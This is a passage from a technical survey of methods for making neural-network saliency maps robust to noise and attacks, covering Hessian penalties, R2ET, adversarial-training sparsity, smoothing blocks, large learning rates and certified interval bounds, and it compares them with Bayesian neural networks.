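The table adds a network trained with all three measures to the earlier noise test, which correlated the maps from before and after noise was added. A network could also lower its Hessian norm by multiplying its score by a small constant, which would leave the relative relevance of the pixels unchanged. Such scaling can't explain the improvement in the table, because correlation ignores scale.

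| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Weight decay, softplus and Hessian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images adversarial, but they did not optimise the noise to change the saliency map. The penalty reduces curvature in every direction, including the ones an attacker would use, so it should also help against attacks, though this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

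### Protecting the ranking of the top features

People usually look only at the most relevant features. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore train a network to keep its top $k$ features above the rest. For a top feature $i$ and another feature $j$, let $h_{ij}=R_i-R_j$ be the gap in relevance. They define ranking thickness as the average gap along straight lines from $x$ to nearby inputs. For perturbations of length at most $\epsilon$, they bound it from below by

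$$h_{ij}(x)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\lVert\nabla R_i(x)-\nabla R_j(x)\rVert.$$

Training can raise this bound by widening the gap or lowering the curvature. Suppose one network has a gap of 0.1 that can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance, and a second has a gap of 1 that can shrink by at most 5. The ranking cannot flip within a distance of 0.1 in the first network or 0.2 in the second. The second network's ranking is more stable despite its higher curvature, so a Hessian penalty alone is not enough, because it measures curvature and ignores the gap.

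Their method, R2ET, uses both terms:

$$L = L_0-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\lVert H(x)\rVert.$$

The word "provable" in the title overstates what the bound guarantees. The bound uses the Hessian only at $x$, so it is valid only to first order, and it fails if the gradient changes little at $x$ but sharply nearby. Thickness is an average, so it can stay positive even when the ranking has flipped at the attacked input.

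The table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed in the top $k$ after an attack on the ranking. Adult and COMPAS are tabular datasets, and ADHD consists of graphs. The value of $k$ is 8 for the tabular datasets and 50 for the others. Adversarial training here used single-step perturbations aimed at the ranking.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
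| Ordinary | 87.6 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| Adversarial training | 68.4 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

On the two image datasets, the Hessian penalty does about as well as R2ET, so the ranking term adds little. On ADHD, the ranking term adds 13 percentage points. On the tabular data, softplus alone beats both methods. Weight decay barely helps on images, unlike under Gaussian noise.

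The results also depend heavily on the attack. On ADHD, the ordinary network kept 81 per cent of its top features under an attack that maximised the squared distance between the maps, but 45.5 per cent under the ranking attack.

### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

By the first-order argument behind FGSM, adversarial training with a budget of $r$ per pixel approximately minimises

$$L + r\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

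The extra term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute values and tends to set many values to exactly zero.

Suppose that $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$ and that the correct score is $x_1$. Every linear score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1+\tfrac12w_2=1$ fits the data. Of these, the weights $(1,0)$ have the smallest sum of absolute values, so the $\ell_1$ penalty removes the second feature from the map. The weights $(0.8, 0.4)$ have the smallest sum of squares, and they are also the posterior mean under independent Gaussian priors of equal variance.

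The weights $(0.8, 0.4)$ point along the line that contains the data, while the sparse weights $(1,0)$ also have a component normal to that line, $(0.2,-0.4)$. Adversarial training and Bayesian averaging can thus produce different maps for the same predictions, and in this example only Bayesian averaging removes the normal component of the gradient.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of the $\ell_1$ argument for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their training objective combines the loss, weight decay and a penalty on how far an attack can push the score in the wrong direction. It coincides with standard adversarial training only for certain losses. They let the numbers of examples and neurons grow while the attack budget and weight decay shrink at matched rates. Some sequence of the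 trained networks then converges to a function that minimises

$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

among all functions with the lowest expected loss. Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay cost of representing $f$ with an infinitely wide layer, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack budget.

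For most classifiers, this limit probably does not explain the sparsity. Lunk and colleagues assume that data occur throughout the input region, which rules out a lower-dimensional data manifold. Under that assumption, the usual cross-entropy loss has only one minimiser because it is strictly convex in the score, so the $\ell_1$ term does not affect which solution is reached in the limit. In practice, the sparsity more likely comes from training with a budget above zero, as the first-order argument suggests.

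Experiments by Lunk and colleagues fit that argument. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and five random seeds, and also measured published ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks had smaller and sparser gradients, even at budgets where accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary training. The trend also held for a measure of sparsity that ignores the gradient's overall size. Neither weight decay nor training against attacks of limited $\ell_2$ length increased sparsity by that measure.

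### Adding smoothing inside the network

A sparse saliency map isn't necessarily stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured both properties in adversarially trained networks. Under Gaussian noise, these networks' maps stayed more similar to the originals than ordinary networks' maps did. But the adversarially trained networks did worse on relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs.

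To improve ROS, Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block of the network. If $A$ is the array of activations there, the block outputs

$$A+C\big(G(A)\big),$$

where $G$ is a Gaussian blur and $C$ is a learned mixing of the channels. Since the unblurred $A$ is still part of the sum, sharp detail can still reach later layers.

The table gives results for input-gradient maps. The Gini index measures sparsity and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the relevance. Lower ROS is better.

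| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gini | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
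| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered most of the lost ROS on Fashion MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, it also lowered accuracy by four percentage points, on top of the 25 lost to adversarial training.

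The loss in ROS may arise partly because ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the outputs. Suppose an ordinary network's map changes by 0.5 when its outputs change by 1, a ratio of 0.5. If adversarial training reduces both changes to 0.3, the ratio rises to 1 even though the map has become more stable.

Sixty-five graduate students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. A map can score well on this measure by tracing the object's outline, even if the network relies on something else. A test that removed pixels showed no general loss of faithfulness, although the score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion MNIST fell from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28 with smoothing.

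### Stability from a large learning rate

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour argue that ordinary gradient descent can stabilise explanations without an added penalty if the learning rate is large enough.

Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the distance grows and training leaves the minimum. A large learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp minima.

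This limits curvature with respect to the weights, whereas a saliency map depends on the inputs. The connection comes from the way each layer multiplies its weights $W_l$ by its input $h_{l-1}$. The gradient with respect to $W_l$ is proportional to the size of $h_{l-1}$, and the gradient with respect to the image passes through $W_l$. Adding up the layers gives

$$c(x)\,\lVert\nabla_xS\rVert^2\le\lVert\nabla_WS\rVert^2,\qquad c(x)=\sum_l\frac{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert^2}{\lVert W_l\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla_xh_{l-1}\rVert^2}.$$

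Small weight gradients therefore imply small input gradients unless $c(x)$ is small. Near convergence, the curvature of the loss is roughly proportional to the square of these gradients, so a flat minimum in weight space also limits curvature in input space.

Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that raising the learning rate should not increase the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, up to approximation. Their proof assumes a twice-differentiable loss, training close to convergence, and a $c(x)$ that does not fall as the learning rate rises. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about $c(x)$, because the input gradients could grow if $c(x)$ fell faster than the squared weight gradients.

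They tested the idea on Imagenette. Their sensitivity score is the largest change in the map's direction that an attack found, minus a penalty for changing the output. The score can reach about 2, and lower is better.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
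| Smoother activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Training with the penalty on the input gradient took about four times as much computation as ordinary training, while using the large learning rate took no more than ordinary training. The large rate also raised ResNet50's accuracy by six points, so the ordinary network was probably not well tuned. Developers who choose the learning rate for accuracy may already get much of this stability.

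Changing ResNet50's activation function after training produced a perfectly stable saliency map, but the altered network was only as accurate as guessing among ten classes. Beta-smoothing may have a similar problem, because its maps also explain a network altered after training.

The low sensitivities of the ReLU networks may understate how easily their explanations can be changed. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the log-probability of the predicted class instead of its raw score. The softmax gives the log-probability a usable second derivative even in a ReLU network, so they attack the saliency map without substituting softplus. But this derivative reflects only shifts in the class probabilities, not nearby ReLU kinks, so the attack has less information to use on a ReLU network than on one with smooth activations.

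### The limit for softmax attention

The attention weights in a transformer are another kind of explanation. They show how strongly one part of an image draws on the others. Softmax makes these weights positive and makes them sum to one. Their entropy is highest when they are all equal and falls as attention concentrates on a few parts.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in the attention weights decreases as the minimum entropy the layer can reach rises. If two weights must always be (0.5, 0.5), no attack can change them. If they can range from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), they can change by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.13. A larger learning rate increases the norm of the matrices that produce the attention scores, which lowers the minimum entropy and allows the weights to change more. Raising the learning rate can therefore make attention maps less stable, even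 though it stabilises gradient maps.

The result covers every pattern above the entropy minimum, including patterns that no small change to the image could produce. It shows that low entropy permits unstable attention, but not that low entropy causes the instability. In measurements on ViT-B/16, with 500 images per learning rate, attention further from uniform was also more sensitive.

Kernel attention drops the softmax normalisation and applies a simple function to each entry of the vectors being compared. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, larger learning rates made the attention maps more stable, as they had for gradient maps. This effect depended heavily on which function was used. Kernel attention can't reuse pretrained weights, and all these networks were trained from scratch on small datasets.

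### Certified bounds

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute limits on the change in a saliency map that no attack within a given radius can exceed. An attack gives only a lower bound on the largest possible change. Their algorithm starts with an interval for each input feature and passes these intervals forwards and backwards through the network to get an interval for each component of the input gradient. This takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

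In the example network $S=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+3x_2)$, if each feature may change by up to 0.1 from $(2,1)$, the input to the first hidden neuron stays between 0.8 and 1.2, and the input to the second stays between 4.6 and 5.4. Both inputs stay positive, so both neurons stay on and the saliency map is $(3,1)$ throughout the region.

At $(1.01,1)$ with a radius of 0.01, the input to the first neuron ranges from −0.01 to 0.03, so its slope could be anything from 0 to 1. The algorithm then gives the interval from 1 to 3 for both features. Away from the kink, the only maps that occur are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, but the intervals also allow $(3,3)$, which is impossible. In deep networks, this overestimation accumulates from layer to layer.

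Training can narrow the intervals by adding their total width to the loss:

$$L=L_0+\alpha\sum_i(u_i-l_i),$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits for feature $i$. A total width of zero would make the network exactly linear within the region. In a two-dimensional test, a strong enough penalty made the whole classifier linear.

Wicker and colleagues trained their medical image networks with a perturbation radius of 0.01 and certified them at 0.025, about 6 of 255 brightness levels. The larger radius is an eighth of the one used in the Bayesian experiments. Among these networks, only those trained with their penalty had useful certificates. The penalty lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on chest X-rays, 5 on skin images and 20 on blood cells. On blood cells, it raised the share of images with a certified explanation from zero to 73 per cent. Separate certificates cover changes of up to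 2.5 per cent in every weight.

The criterion determines what a certificate rules out. For the images, the main criterion was that the map could not come close to any of twenty targets, each a bright patch in a corner. An untargeted test on MNIST allowed the worst-case map to be up to twice as long as the original. This criterion does not exclude a map with all its signs reversed, because that map has the same length as the original.

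The images were only 28 pixels wide, and the largest networks had a little over half a million weights. For a network like VGG-16, the intervals become too wide to be useful. The method also doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which are standard parts of image classifiers.

### Cost and guarantees compared with Bayesian inference

| Approach | Extra computation in training | Largest network tested | What the theory covers |
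|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian penalty | Additional backward passes | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Any change, but too loosely to be useful |
| R2ET | Additional backward passes | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Average ranking gap, to first order |
| Large learning rate | None | ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, Imagenette | Expected curvature, under assumptions |
| Certified training | About four forward passes per bound | Small convolutional network | Every change within the radius |
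| BNN with VI | Roughly twice the parameters | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Average gradient on a linear data manifold |
| BNN with HMC | About 2,000 passes over the data | Two hidden layers, MNIST | Average gradient on a linear data manifold |

The HMC figure comes from 200 samples, including warm-up. Each sample took ten gradient steps, and each step used the full training set. Wicker and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 35 passes through the training set.

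A certificate could in principle also cover a posterior-mean map. For a fixed set of sampled networks, averaging their lower limits and their upper limits gives valid limits for the mean map. But these limits don't account for cancellation between networks. For the partner scores $x_1\pm10\sin(1000\,x_1)(x_2-\tfrac12)$, the relevance of $x_2$ always averages to zero, yet each network's interval runs from −10 to 10, and so does the averaged interval. A useful certificate for a BNN would have to track how the sampled networks change together.

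The Bayesian study by Carbone and colleagues included an adversarially trained baseline, but adversarial training is not reliably the strongest alternative. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it protected the top features of MNIST images less well than ordinary training, while a Hessian penalty protected them far better. A BNN should therefore also be compared with a softplus network that has matching weight decay, a Hessian penalty and a well-tuned learning rate, under the same direct attack on the saliency map.
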